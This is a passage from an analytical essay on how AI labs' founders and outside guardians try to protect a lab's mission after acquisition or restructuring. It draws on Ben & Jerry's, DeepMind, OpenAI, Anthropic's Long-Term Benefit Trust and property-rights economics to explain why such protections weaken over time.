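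In May the independent directors filed a fourth amended complaint, which accused Unilever of a "coordinated effort" to strip the board of its powers, according to BakeryAndSnacks' *Ben & Jerry’s and Unilever’s court battle enters a decisive phase* (2026). On 21 August Judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the ten claims and part of an eighth, according to Stempel's *Judge narrows Ben & Jerry's lawsuit accusing Unilever of silencing social activism*. He held that the independent directors and the foundation had no right to sue on behalf of Ben & Jerry's. DairyReporter's *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry’s claims against Unilever* (2026) reports that disputes over payments and the board's governance can continue. Magnum, which has replaced Unilever as the main defendant, welcomed the ruling, according to Mishra's *Magnum welcomes pruning of Ben & Jerry’s lawsuit* (2026).

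The ruling also matters for other acquired companies. If only Ben & Jerry's can bring its own claims, then Magnum, which controls it, can decide whether anyone sues Magnum. DeepMind's agreement with Google may have the same flaw, because DeepMind became Google's subsidiary after signing it. Founders can avoid the problem by giving the guardian its own right to sue, its own money for lawyers, and a seat that the parent cannot remove by changing the bylaws.

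Ben & Jerry's mission was in one respect easier to protect than an AI lab's would be, because some customers buy its ice cream for its politics and a parent that silences the brand may lose sales. A military customer for an AI model has no such reason to care what the lab's founders promised. Ben Cohen, the other founder, is now relying on public opinion rather than the contract. Fortune's *They ain't got no soul* (2026) describes his "Free Ben & Jerry's" campaign, which is pressing Magnum to sell the company.

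AI companies have tried several other kinds of guardian. The table compares them with the Ben & Jerry's board.

| Guardian | Who appoints it | What it can block | Pay or financial interest | Who can remove it | Who can sue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben & Jerry's independent directors | Each other | Threats to the social mission or brand | Fees from Ben & Jerry's | In practice, the parent; the case continues | The company; the directors cannot sue in its name |
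| Advisory panels at DeepMind Health and Google | The company | Nothing | The company funds their work | The company | Nobody |
| OpenAI's nonprofit board in 2023 | Its own members | Any decision, including by dismissing the chief executive | Independent directors held no shares | Its own members | Mainly state attorneys general |
| Directors of a public benefit corporation | Usually shareholders | Whatever any board can block | Fees and often shares | Usually shareholders | Shareholders with a large enough stake |
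| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Its trustees | Nothing directly; it elects most of the directors | Trustees have no financial stake, by design | Its trustees, when annual terms end | The company and some large stockholders |
| OpenAI's nonprofit since October 2025 | Its own members | Release of a model; it can also dismiss the company's directors | The nonprofit owns about a quarter of the company | Its own members | Mainly state attorneys general |

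### Advisory panels

DeepMind set up a panel of independent reviewers for its health business in 2016. The business was already controversial because a London hospital trust had given DeepMind the records of about 1.6 million patients to help build its app for doctors. DeepMind chose the reviewers, including their chair, the former member of parliament Julian Huppert, and gave them a budget to commission their own experts. The reviewers could question staff, read contracts and publish their findings, but they could not stop any of DeepMind's work.

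In their second report, in June 2018, the reviewers used that freedom to urge DeepMind Health to explain its business model and to warn that its ties to Alphabet could give it too much market power. When Google took over the health business that November, DeepMind said the panel was unlikely to be the right structure for a global operation. The reviewers had no contract to enforce, but their reports gave hospitals and journalists information that DeepMind might not have volunteered. DeepMind's secret Ethics Board is not known to have done as much.

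Google's own attempt lasted only nine days. On 26 March 2019 it announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, eight outsiders who would meet four times that year to discuss the ethics of its AI work. More than 2,000 employees petitioned against one member, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her views on transgender people and immigration. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, before it had met.

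Executives who have dealt with outside advisers complain that the advisers serve their own reputations. An adviser gains attention by criticising a famous company and loses respect by seeming too close to it, so even a sensible product may get a hostile report. Some advisers also have business interests, as DeepMind found when people it had invited to its ethics meeting backed a competitor. Executives who expect their plans to reach the press will share less with an advisory panel, which then has less information to work with.

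The complaint that outside advisers grandstand is fair, but insiders have interests too, and theirs are usually larger. A manager whose bonus depends on a launch is hardly a more neutral judge of it than a professor who wants to look principled. Companies also announce advisory panels mainly to benefit from the advisers' reputations, and an adviser's approval reassures people only because approving something harmful would damage that reputation. Companies can deal with grandstanding by agreeing in advance what stays confidential and what the panel may publish, but they cannot reasonably expect public credibility from advisers who are never free to disagree in public.

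### OpenAI's board in November 2023

OpenAI's nonprofit board had all the legal power that those panels lacked. It controlled the for-profit company, elected its own members and could dismiss the chief executive. Microsoft had invested billions but had no seat or vote on the board. The 3-3-3 board that Alphabet once offered DeepMind would have been weaker, because its independent directors would have needed other directors' support to win a vote.

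OpenAI's six-member board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, with the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and three outside directors voting in favour. The other two members were Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman. Sutskever had written a report at the directors' request that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", Piedmont Exedra reported from Sutskever's testimony in 2026. But the board told the public only that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it, and it gave the staff few details.

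Within three days Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any OpenAI employee who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Five days after the dismissal, the board voted to bring Altman back, with Sutskever voting in favor. He testified that he had feared the instability would destroy OpenAI and called his change of vote "a Hail Mary".

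Microsoft's licence made the staff's threat to leave for Microsoft believable. Microsoft already had rights to OpenAI's technology and ran it on its own machines, so the staff could have continued much of their work there. The board could have kept OpenAI's name, contracts and legal ownership of the models, but it would have had almost nobody to develop the models.

Satya Nadella described this position that week in an interview with the journalist Kara Swisher. He said Microsoft had the people, the computing power and the data, and "we are below them, above them, around them". Microsoft supplied the computers that ran OpenAI's models and sold products built on those models. Nadella testified in May 2026 that he had wanted so much access because Microsoft was taking "a massive dependency on OpenAI", GeekWire reported. That is a normal precaution for a customer, but the access could work against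 the board even if Nadella had not planned to use it that way.

Microsoft also had some influence over the next board. Altman and others at OpenAI asked for Nadella's views on possible directors. He objected to Diane Greene, who had run Google's cloud business, and Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. He suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, whom OpenAI later appointed. The board could have ignored him, as Nadella testified, but it had little reason to start another fight after just losing one with its staff and Microsoft, its main supplier.

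The directors weakened their own position, so the episode does not prove that legal control of a lab is worthless. They acted without first winning over senior managers, and they could not or would not explain themselves to people who had trusted Altman for years. Many employees were also about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale at risk. WilmerHale, the law firm that reviewed the events for OpenAI's new board, found in March 2024 that the old directors had acted within their authority, but that Altman's conduct had not required them to dismiss him. A better-prepared board with a clearer case might have kept more of the staff, but it would still have faced the same offer from Microsoft.

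The guardian of a lab therefore needs to keep its researchers' support as well as its own legal powers. It also has to watch the lab's licences and supply contracts, because each may make it easier for staff to leave together.

### Public benefit corporations

Several AI companies, including Inflection, have written their mission into their legal form by becoming public benefit corporations (PBCs). Their directors must weigh shareholders' returns, the company's stated purpose and the interests of people the company affects. In Delaware, where most American labs incorporate, a PBC must also report to shareholders on its progress at least every two years.

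Public benefit corporation (PBC) status mainly protects directors who want to put the mission first. In an ordinary Delaware company, directors who have decided to sell control for cash must generally seek the highest price. PBC directors have more freedom to reject a high offer from a buyer who would abandon the mission, but the law does not require them to. A court will accept their decision if they were informed, had no personal interest in it and made a choice that a sensible person could approve.

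Members of the public cannot sue over how directors balance profit against the company's stated purpose, even if that purpose names them. Shareholders can, but only if they own at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. Investors with that much money at stake are more likely to complain that the company earned too little than that it did too little good.

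A full acquisition removes even this protection. The parent becomes the only shareholder, so nobody else can bring the claim, and it can vote to delete the purpose from the charter. Since 2020, Delaware has required only an ordinary majority for this, down from two-thirds.

Elon Musk's xAI gave up its public-benefit status without being acquired. Musk founded it in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, that state's version of a PBC, with a purpose that included a material positive impact on society. By May 2024 it had dropped the status, and the change went largely unnoticed until CNBC reported it in August 2025. A few months before the change, Musk had sued OpenAI for abandoning its own mission. The owners of a private company can usually make such a change without telling anyone, so the label gives customers and staff limited assurance.

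Anthropic is also a PBC and has just sold shares to the public. Its charter commits it to developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (June 2026) suggested that this duty could lead some investors to discount the stock. If so, the company would be cheaper to buy, so its mission would need some other protection.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

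Anthropic's main defence of its mission is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which holds a special class of stock, Class T, with no claim on profits. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the securities filing for its share offering, this stock lets the trust elect and remove a majority of the board. The filing describes the trustees as financially disinterested people with expertise in areas such as AI safety and national security.

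Anthropic's trust has five trustee seats, one of which was empty at the time of the offering. The trustees appoint one another by majority vote after notifying a committee of Anthropic's board, and they serve one-year terms that they can renew without limit, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). They elect four of the company's seven directors, but filling one of those four seats requires an additional approval.

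The founders control most other votes. Their shared company holds a single Class F share with 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the election of the other three directors. Those who bought Class A shares in the public offering together hold the remaining 49.9%. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that if most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote, the Class F vote follows the split among Class A holders.

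A platform company that made a hostile bid for Anthropic could offer a high price for every Class A share and still lose a general vote to the founders. Under Delaware law, a merger also needs the board's approval before shareholders vote, and the trust elects most of the board. The buyer would therefore have to win over both the founders and the directors the trust elects, or find a way to change the rules.

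Amazon and Google have no easier route to control, although they owned 14.6% and 13.4% of Anthropic after the offering. They hold Class N shares, which normally carry no vote. These generally become Class A shares when an unaffiliated buyer acquires them, but the new votes still come out of the same 49.9%. Both companies have influence through Anthropic's need for computing power, which the share structure does not reduce. Zinner points out that suppliers' contracts give them rights that their shares do not, for example if Anthropic misses a rent payment, though there is no sign that they have used these rights to pressure it.

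The most important part of the trust's design is the rules for changing it, which have themselves changed. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a critical essay, highlighted an early provision that let a large enough majority of stockholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The lawyers who described the design called this a "failsafe" against the trustees. It would also have helped a buyer, who could have gained the votes by acquiring enough shares. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) found no such override in the company's charter shortly before the offering. Converting the trust's stock required the trust's consent. The writer concluded that any way to dismantle the trust must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

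The filing for the public offering created a Class E stock for employees other than the founders, which votes "only on certain limited matters". *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes from the filing that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. This would formalise what happened at OpenAI in 2023, when the staff and the chief executive together defeated the board. It is a better defence against an outside buyer than the old stockholder majority, because the buyer would have to persuade people who work at Anthropic. But it is a weaker check on the founders, because employees often owe them their jobs and much of their wealth.

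*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the filing also denies the trust authority over strategy and daily operations. Trustees who dislike a decision can advise against it or replace directors, but the directors must still use their own judgement. The charter entitles the trustees to advance notice of certain steps so that they can act in time. According to loops, these steps include the transfer of a sufficiently capable model. This notice matters because a platform company could get much of what it wanted through a licence, which would not normally need a shareholder vote.

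Few people can sue the trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust if they neglect their task. The trust is a purpose trust, which exists to serve an aim and so lacks the beneficiaries who could sue in an ordinary trust, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). The trust agreement can be enforced by the company and by groups of stockholders who have owned enough of the company for long enough. None of them represents humanity, which the trust is meant to benefit. They also have a financial interest in Anthropic, while the trustees are supposed to have none.

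The founders' share lapses after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven in their shared company. The trust's share has no end date, so the trust will matter more as the founders leave. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic at that point, but thinks it looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. Its current members are the global-health executive Neil Shah, the national-security expert Richard Fontaine, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. All are experienced, and a buyer would probably struggle to impress three of them with money or technical claims alone, but none has made a career of studying how AI systems fail. The trustees could fill that gap by choosing directors with that expertise.

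### The attorneys general and OpenAI

Officials outside OpenAI can enforce its mission because OpenAI began as a charity. American charities must use their assets for their stated purposes, and state attorneys general can sue when they do not. OpenAI is incorporated in Delaware and has its headquarters in California, so when it sought to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, the attorneys general of those states, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, could have gone to court to stop it.

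They negotiated instead, and in October 2025 each agreed not to oppose the change in return for a set of conditions:

- the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them;
- on questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, and not shareholders' profits;
- a safety committee of the foundation can order the company to hold back a model, even one that meets the company's own standards for release;
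- within a year, at least two of the foundation's directors, including the committee's chair, must not sit on the company's board;
- OpenAI must give the attorneys general advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

The condition on safety is stricter than anything in PBC law, which only requires directors to balance competing interests. The committee can also veto releases outright, whether or not anyone has decided that AGI has arrived.

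The weak point is the foundation's independence. When the deal was made, most of its directors also sat on the company's board and could easily outvote the two who did not. The foundation's stake of about 26% was worth some $130 billion at the time. That money can fund a great deal of charity, but the foundation loses money whenever it delays a profitable model, a conflict that Anthropic's trustees do not face.

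Enforcement depends on two elected attorneys general whose offices have many other duties. They can demand documents and go to court without owning shares, and OpenAI cannot dismiss them. But they can act only on what they learn, and their successors may be less interested in AI. They probably had the most leverage before the restructuring, when OpenAI needed their cooperation to raise money.

### Musk v. OpenAI

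Musk tried to enforce the same charitable mission as a private citizen. He had given OpenAI about $38 million in its early years, and he accused OpenAI, Altman and Brockman of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, and Microsoft of aiding the breach. Capital Brief's *California jury sides with OpenAI, finds Musk claims filed too late* reports that he wanted the court to undo the conversion to a for-profit company, remove Altman and Brockman, and award more than $180 billion in damages. Other reports put the damages he sought at $134 billion.

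Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over and sold the Picassos. OpenAI's lawyers replied that Musk's donations came with no conditions and that OpenAI had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind. Musk was awkwardly placed to defend the mission because he ran a competing lab that had dropped its own public purpose. Sutskever also testified that Musk had insisted on control when OpenAI's founders first discussed a for-profit company in 2017.

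On 18 May 2026 a nine-person jury took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. OPB reported that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding, though she could have rejected it because the jury was advisory. Musk had known about the conduct he complained of as early as 2021 but did not sue until 2024, after a three-year limit had run out. To support the argument that he sued too late, Microsoft's lawyer had asked Nadella whether Musk objected to the partnership in 2019, 2020 or 2023, and Nadella said no each time.

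The jurors never considered whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. Molo believes he would have won on that question, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*. The verdict therefore leaves the question open, but it should worry anyone who hopes to defend a mission in court. Missions tend to change through a series of deals, each of which looks tolerable when it happens. Ben & Jerry's sued early, in 2022, and failed to get an injunction because the harm was still speculative. Musk waited until OpenAI had become one of the world's most valuable companies, and by then the deadline to sue had passed.

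Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026). His chances look poor because appeals courts rarely overturn findings of fact, and the judge said so much evidence supported this one that she had been ready to dismiss the case "on the spot", as Fortune reported in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). Even if he wins the appeal, he will still have to prove that OpenAI broke a charitable trust.

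## Why protections weaken over time

A protection can be legally sound on the day of a sale and worth little five years later, even if nobody breaks it. Economists have studied the general problem since the 1980s. They call a contract incomplete when it does not settle what happens in every situation, and almost any contract meant to last for years is incomplete. The parties have to bargain again over whatever it leaves open, and by then one of them may be in a much weaker position.

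### Ownership and the decisions a contract leaves open

*The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (Grossman and Hart, 1986) gave the idea that owners hold residual control its modern form. In one of its examples, a publisher orders a fixed number of copies of a book and then finds it could sell more. If the contract does not mention a second print run, the owner of the printing press decides whether there will be one.

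Their model has two companies and two dates. At the first date the companies sign a contract, and each manager then puts in work that is worth most inside the relationship and that no court could measure. By the second date the open decisions have become clear, and the managers bargain over them, splitting equally whatever they gain compared with having no agreement. Bargaining costs nothing and both sides know the same facts, so they always reach the decision that is best for the two of them together. The damage happens earlier, when each manager decides how much work to put in by looking at

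½ × (benefit without an agreement) + ½ × (benefit with an agreement)

even though the talks never actually fail. Buying the other company improves the buyer's position without an agreement and worsens the seller's. The buyer therefore tends to invest too much and the acquired company too little.

This reasoning implies that a lab's staff will put less effort into work whose value depends on what the parent later decides. A researcher who drafts limits on military contracts, as Alex Turner did at DeepMind, achieves little if the parent ignores them. Grossman and Hart expect no such loss of effort where the parent's decisions do not affect the benefit of extra effort. Scientists who mainly want to make discoveries may work as hard as before, so a lab can stay productive under a parent while its staff put less effort into limiting how its technology is used.

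Grossman and Hart argue that a parent company cannot bind itself to interfere only when doing so would help both sides, because residual control consists of powers that nobody could list in advance. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999), in *Informal Authority in Organizations*, argue that no contract can safely delegate a decision inside a company, since the boss can always overturn it. A boss can still delegate informally, but the arrangement lasts only while the boss gains more from keeping it than from breaking it. DeepMind's "operational autonomy" seems to have been an informal arrangement of this kind.

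Grossman and Hart's evidence comes from American insurance. Agents who owned their client lists brought in about 65% of premiums for property and casualty cover, but only about 12% for life insurance. Renewals depend more on the agent's effort in property and casualty insurance, so it makes sense for the agent to own the list there. By the same logic, a lab should stay independent unless the platform company's investment matters more than the researchers' effort.

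### Power over people

*Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (Hart and Moore, 1990) treats ownership as the power to exclude people from an asset. A customer who dislikes a supplier's work can only stop dealing with the whole company, but an owner can dismiss one person and keep everything else. Employees know this, so they tend to learn skills useful to whoever controls the assets they work with.

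Their main example is a yacht. A chef can spend 100 to learn a cuisine that a rich passenger values at 240. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef has to split the 240 three ways with the skipper and the passenger. The chef's share of 80 would not cover the training, so the chef does not learn the cuisine. If the passenger owns the yacht, the chef needs only the passenger's agreement, because another skipper is easy to find. The chef and the passenger then split the 240, so the chef can expect 120 and learns the cuisine.

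The parent company owns the chips an acquired lab uses, so ambitious researchers have a reason to choose projects the parent wants, even if no one orders them to. A founder who cannot promise them chips or promotions will find it harder to keep them on other projects.

Hart and Moore accept that a boss does not own what employees know. Rajan and Zingales (1998), in *Power in a Theory of the Firm*, argue that a company can give people power through access to critical resources as well as through ownership. Access can motivate people better than ownership because the power it brings depends more on their making the right investment.

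In a later article, *The Influence of the Financial Revolution on the Nature of Firms*, Rajan and Zingales describe how Maurice Saatchi, chairman of the advertising agency Saatchi and Saatchi, left with many key executives and some important clients after investors tried to cut his pay. The investors still owned the agency, but his colleagues and clients were used to working with him and would have been less productive without him. Hassabis had similar power at DeepMind in 2019. Such power lasts only while researchers do better work with the founder than they would with the parent's other teams.

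To prevent such walkouts, Rajan and Zingales advise owners to take control early of who reports to whom and who deals with which client, and to use delayed vesting as "glue". Google's decision in 2025 to have DeepMind's technology chief report directly to Pichai may have weakened Hassabis's hold by changing a reporting line, whether or not that was the purpose.

The two economists were writing when easy finance had made machines and buildings simple to replace, which moved power from owners to skilled staff. Chicago Booth explains that employees in the early twentieth century had obeyed because they had little choice. AI researchers today have many possible employers, but a team that leaves still needs chips. Axios expects the winner of the AI race to be whoever "can afford to keep the lights on". A team that leaves one platform company may therefore soon depend on another.

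All of these theories can make control look more clear-cut than it is. *Assets, Attributes, and Ownership* criticises the property-rights literature for assuming that owners can enforce their residual rights perfectly, even though monitoring how others use an asset takes time and money. Enforcement is harder for founders with a contractual right than for the parent company, which keeps the records.

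### A bargaining example

Suppose, for illustration, that cooperation between a lab's founders and a platform company is worth 100. Each side's outside option is what it would get without the other. As in Grossman and Hart's model, the two sides split equally whatever exceeds the sum of their outside options.

| Illustrative case | Founders' option | Buyer's option | Left to split | Founders get | Buyer gets |
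|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the sale | 60 | 10 | 30 | 75 | 25 |
| After the sale | 15 | 55 | 30 | 30 | 70 |
| After the sale, if key staff would follow the founders | 40 | 30 | 30 | 55 | 45 |

Before the sale, the founders could accept another bid or keep the lab, while the buyer would have to build a lab of its own. The founders therefore get 75, which is the 60 they could get without this deal plus half of the remaining 30. After the sale, the parent can carry on without the founders because it has the weights, the code and the employment contracts. If the founders leave, they take little more than their reputations, so their share falls to 30, or 15 plus 15.

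Each side gets 50 plus half the difference between its own option and the other side's, so lowering the parent's option by ten helps the founders as much as raising their own by ten. If staff would follow the founders out, the founders' option improves because they could start a serious competitor, and the parent's worsens because few people left there would know how to improve its models. In the example, this raises the founders' share from 30 to 55.

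Unvested stock and bans on recruiting colleagues reduce the founders' share again. If both sides thought the staff equally likely to follow the founders or to stay, and bargained on the average, the founders would get 42.5. An option changes the split in this way only if both sides know about it, so the DeepMind founders' secret plan to leave could not make Google improve its offer.

The fall from 75 to 30 does not mean the parent has cheated anyone. Founders can take most of the 75 in cash at closing, and later bargaining cannot reduce it. The parent can renegotiate only the part they took as promises about the future, and only if a court would not enforce those promises as written. Founders who accept a lower price in return for a promise give up cash, the safest part of their payment, for the part most at risk.

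### What changes after signing

The rival bid usually disappears first, as Facebook's did once Google owned DeepMind. A lab that has not been sold can still attract new offers, as OpenAI did from Amazon, but OpenAI then gave up most of the AGI clause. Better outside offers protect a lab's mission only if the people negotiating still want to protect it.

Founders can afford to leave once their shares have vested, which gives them more bargaining power. But vesting also makes an exit clause like WhatsApp's cheaper for the parent to trigger. Researchers who joined at different times vest on different dates, so there may never be a month when most of them can afford to leave together.

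Merged code and teams, like those behind Gemini, are harder to reverse than either of these. Engineers share code because it saves work, so merging can happen without any plan to weaken the founders. Merging also strengthens the parent's case for keeping everything. Hart and Moore conclude that assets that are useless apart should have one owner, and each year of joint work brings the lab's and the parent's assets closer to that condition.

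Contract definitions also become outdated as technology changes. Grossman and Hart describe a power station that buys coal from the mine next door. Coal can contain too many impurities for a contract to cover each one, although it may be obvious later that the problem is, say, ash. DeepMind's lawyers faced a similar difficulty in 2013. They could name weapons and AGI, but they could hardly have foreseen a general-purpose model that a defence ministry would run on classified networks for any lawful purpose. Broader definitions would cover more cases like this but lead to more disputes about other uses.

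People who made or understood a promise leave or lose influence. The *Book review* of Mallaby's history describes tension between Hassabis and Pichai around 2017. It says Google's founders better understood AI's future but were not active enough in the company to offset Pichai's shorter-term focus. Successors get less credit for keeping someone else's promise and less blame for breaking it. If the lab's founders also leave, the company may lose the only people who remember what a vague clause was meant to prevent.

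Competition increases the revenue a company gives up by keeping its promises. In 2014 Google gave up little by keeping DeepMind out of military work, because DeepMind had almost nothing to sell to an army. By 2026 its competitors were signing contracts with the Pentagon. Baker and colleagues' reasoning helps explain why an informal promise can fail suddenly under such pressure. Suppose, again for illustration, that the goodwill of a lab's staff is worth $100 million a year to the parent, or about $1 billion today at a discount rate of 10%. If breaking the promise would destroy that goodwill, the parent will turn down a forbidden contract worth $500 million but accept one worth $2 billion, even though it values the goodwill equally in both cases.

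Finally, the parties can agree to amend the contract. In Grossman and Hart's model this is an advantage, since neither manager would accept a change that left them worse off. But a mission is mostly meant to benefit people who are not parties to it. OpenAI said the April 2026 amendment would "simplify our partnership" and give both companies flexibility and certainty. It may well do so, but outsiders had no known say in the change, and Willison had to trace the clause's history through successive announcements on OpenAI's website.

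### How long the protections lasted

The table covers formal protections and informal promises, and gives approximate durations where the exact dates are not public.

| Protection or promise | Began | Ended | Lasted | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben & Jerry's independent board majority | 2000 | January 2026 | About 25 years | The parent's new term limits |
| DeepMind's Ethics and Safety Review Agreement | About 2013 | Unknown | Unknown | No public record |
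| DeepMind as a separate lab within Google's group | January 2014 | April 2023 | 9 years 3 months | Merger with Google Brain |
| WhatsApp founders' exit clause | February 2014 | 2018 | About 4 years | The founders' departures |
| WhatsApp without advertising | February 2014 | June 2025 | 11 years 4 months | Meta's decision to show ads |
| DeepMind Health's outside reviewers | 2016 | November 2018 | About 2 years | Google's takeover of the business |
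| Google's ban on weapons and surveillance work | June 2018 | February 2025 | 6 years 8 months | Google's new policy |
| Google's external advisory council | 26 March 2019 | 4 April 2019 | 9 days | Google's decision after staff protests |
| OpenAI board's sole right to declare AGI | July 2019 | October 2025 | 6 years 3 months | Amendment by both parties |
| Expert panel's power over exclusivity and payments | October 2025 | April 2026 | 6 months | Amendment by both parties |
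| xAI's public-benefit status | 2023 | By May 2024 | About a year | The owners' decision |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | 2023 | Still in force | 3 years so far | Not applicable |

Ten of these protections have ended. The parent or owner alone ended seven, the contracting parties agreed to end two, and one lapsed when the founders left. No court struck any of them down. This suggests that founders should worry more about who can change a clause than about whether a judge would uphold it.

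Formal terms did not always last longer than informal promises. WhatsApp stayed ad-free for about seven years after the founders' exit clause ended, and Google's policy on weapons lasted slightly longer than OpenAI's contractual right to declare AGI. A promise can last a long time because the parent has no reason to break it. Ben & Jerry's board first sued Unilever more than twenty years after the acquisition, so a protection's age is weak evidence of how well it would work in a serious dispute.

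The cases are also a biased sample, because failures attract attention. A parent company that drops a pledge makes news, and lawsuits put contracts on the public record, as Musk's did with Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI. A term that works may leave no public record, because a manager reads it and never proposes the forbidden project. DeepMind's agreement with Google could have worked this way. Suppose 100 labs obtain protections and 20 fail. If the public hears about 60% of the failures and 5% of the successes, it will know of 12 failures and 4 successes and conclude that three-quarters of protections fail.

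The known cases can also understate how often protections end. Founders may privately waive a consent right in exchange for money, and a private company can quietly drop its public purpose, as xAI did. The known cases are therefore better evidence of how protections end than of how often they do. A better study would select a group of sale agreements at signing and follow them all for ten years, much as Kim followed acquired employees. Securities filings would supply some of the agreements, though companies often omit side letters and schedules.

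### Possible remedies

An outside enforcer, such as a foundation with its own money and right to sue, can outlast the founders and block amendments. Hart and Moore's results count against giving it a veto. In their model, outsiders with no stake in the work should have no control, because each additional person whose consent is needed takes a share of the gains and leaves the others with less reason to invest. Hart and Moore also find that no more than one person should have a veto over an asset.

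But the model counts only the gains of the people who trade with each other. If a lab's technology could harm strangers, a veto that makes the lab and its parent somewhat less productive may still be worth having. Hart and Moore also describe a case where an outsider is useful. When one of two partners owns an asset that both need, the owner may keep the full return on extra effort while the other keeps half. If they share control with an outsider by majority vote, each keeps two-thirds. The 3-3-3 board that Alphabet offered DeepMind was a similar idea. (Choosing the owner by lottery would do better still, at three-quarters each, but a listed company would struggle to explain this to its shareholders.)

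A contract could keep its definitions current by requiring both sides to review terms such as "military use" or "core technology" at set intervals, perhaps every two years. But each review would reopen the bargain after the founders' position has weakened, so they would be negotiating for a share of 30 rather than 75. If the protection lapses when the two sides cannot agree, the parent gains by refusing every proposal. The parent has a reason to settle if the old terms continue and an arbitrator updates the definitions.

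An objective trigger, such as the amount of computing power used to train a model, leaves less room for argument about whether a protection applies. But the parent can stay just below the threshold, and better training methods may make a model dangerous well before it reaches that threshold. A number can also be irrelevant, like the $100 billion profit test in OpenAI's contract. Triggers tied to an action, such as signing a contract with a defence ministry, should last better than triggers tied to a model's abilities, because it will still be clear in ten years whether the parent has signed such a contract. Action triggers are narrower, though, and a parent can sell through an intermediary unless the contract covers that too.

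Automatic penalties reduce the need for a founder to sue and prove a loss. Grossman and Hart's ideal contract, which they use only as a benchmark, includes a large payment for any departure from the agreed conduct. A sale agreement could come close by making the parent pay a foundation as soon as an auditor confirms a breach listed in the agreement. But if the penalty is fixed at $500 million, a parent that expects to make $2 billion from a forbidden contract will pay it and go ahead. A penalty set at several times the parent's revenue from the breach would be a stronger deterrent, but buyers will resist an unlimited liability and English courts might refuse to enforce it. The auditor also needs access to the parent's contracts, which is unlikely when they are classified.

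Separate custody of the weights is potentially the strongest remedy, because it can prevent a banned use instead of punishing it. A custodian could hold one of the keys needed to decrypt the model and refuse to release that key for certain purposes. In practice, a model with millions of users has to run in the parent's data centres, so the custodian would have to control secure hardware there. Otherwise the parent could obtain an unencrypted copy, and the key would no longer protect the model.

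Hart and Moore's yacht example suggests how this arrangement could discourage investment. In a version where a passenger's planning adds 240 to the yacht's value, the passenger would keep only 80 if the chef owned the galley and the skipper owned the hull, because the gain would be shared with both. With a single owner, the passenger would keep 120 and have more reason to plan. Weights and chips depend on each other in much the same way, so a parent that needs a custodian's consent for each new product may invest less in the model. As with a separate IP company, the parent could also train a replacement outside the custodian's control, possibly using the old model's outputs.
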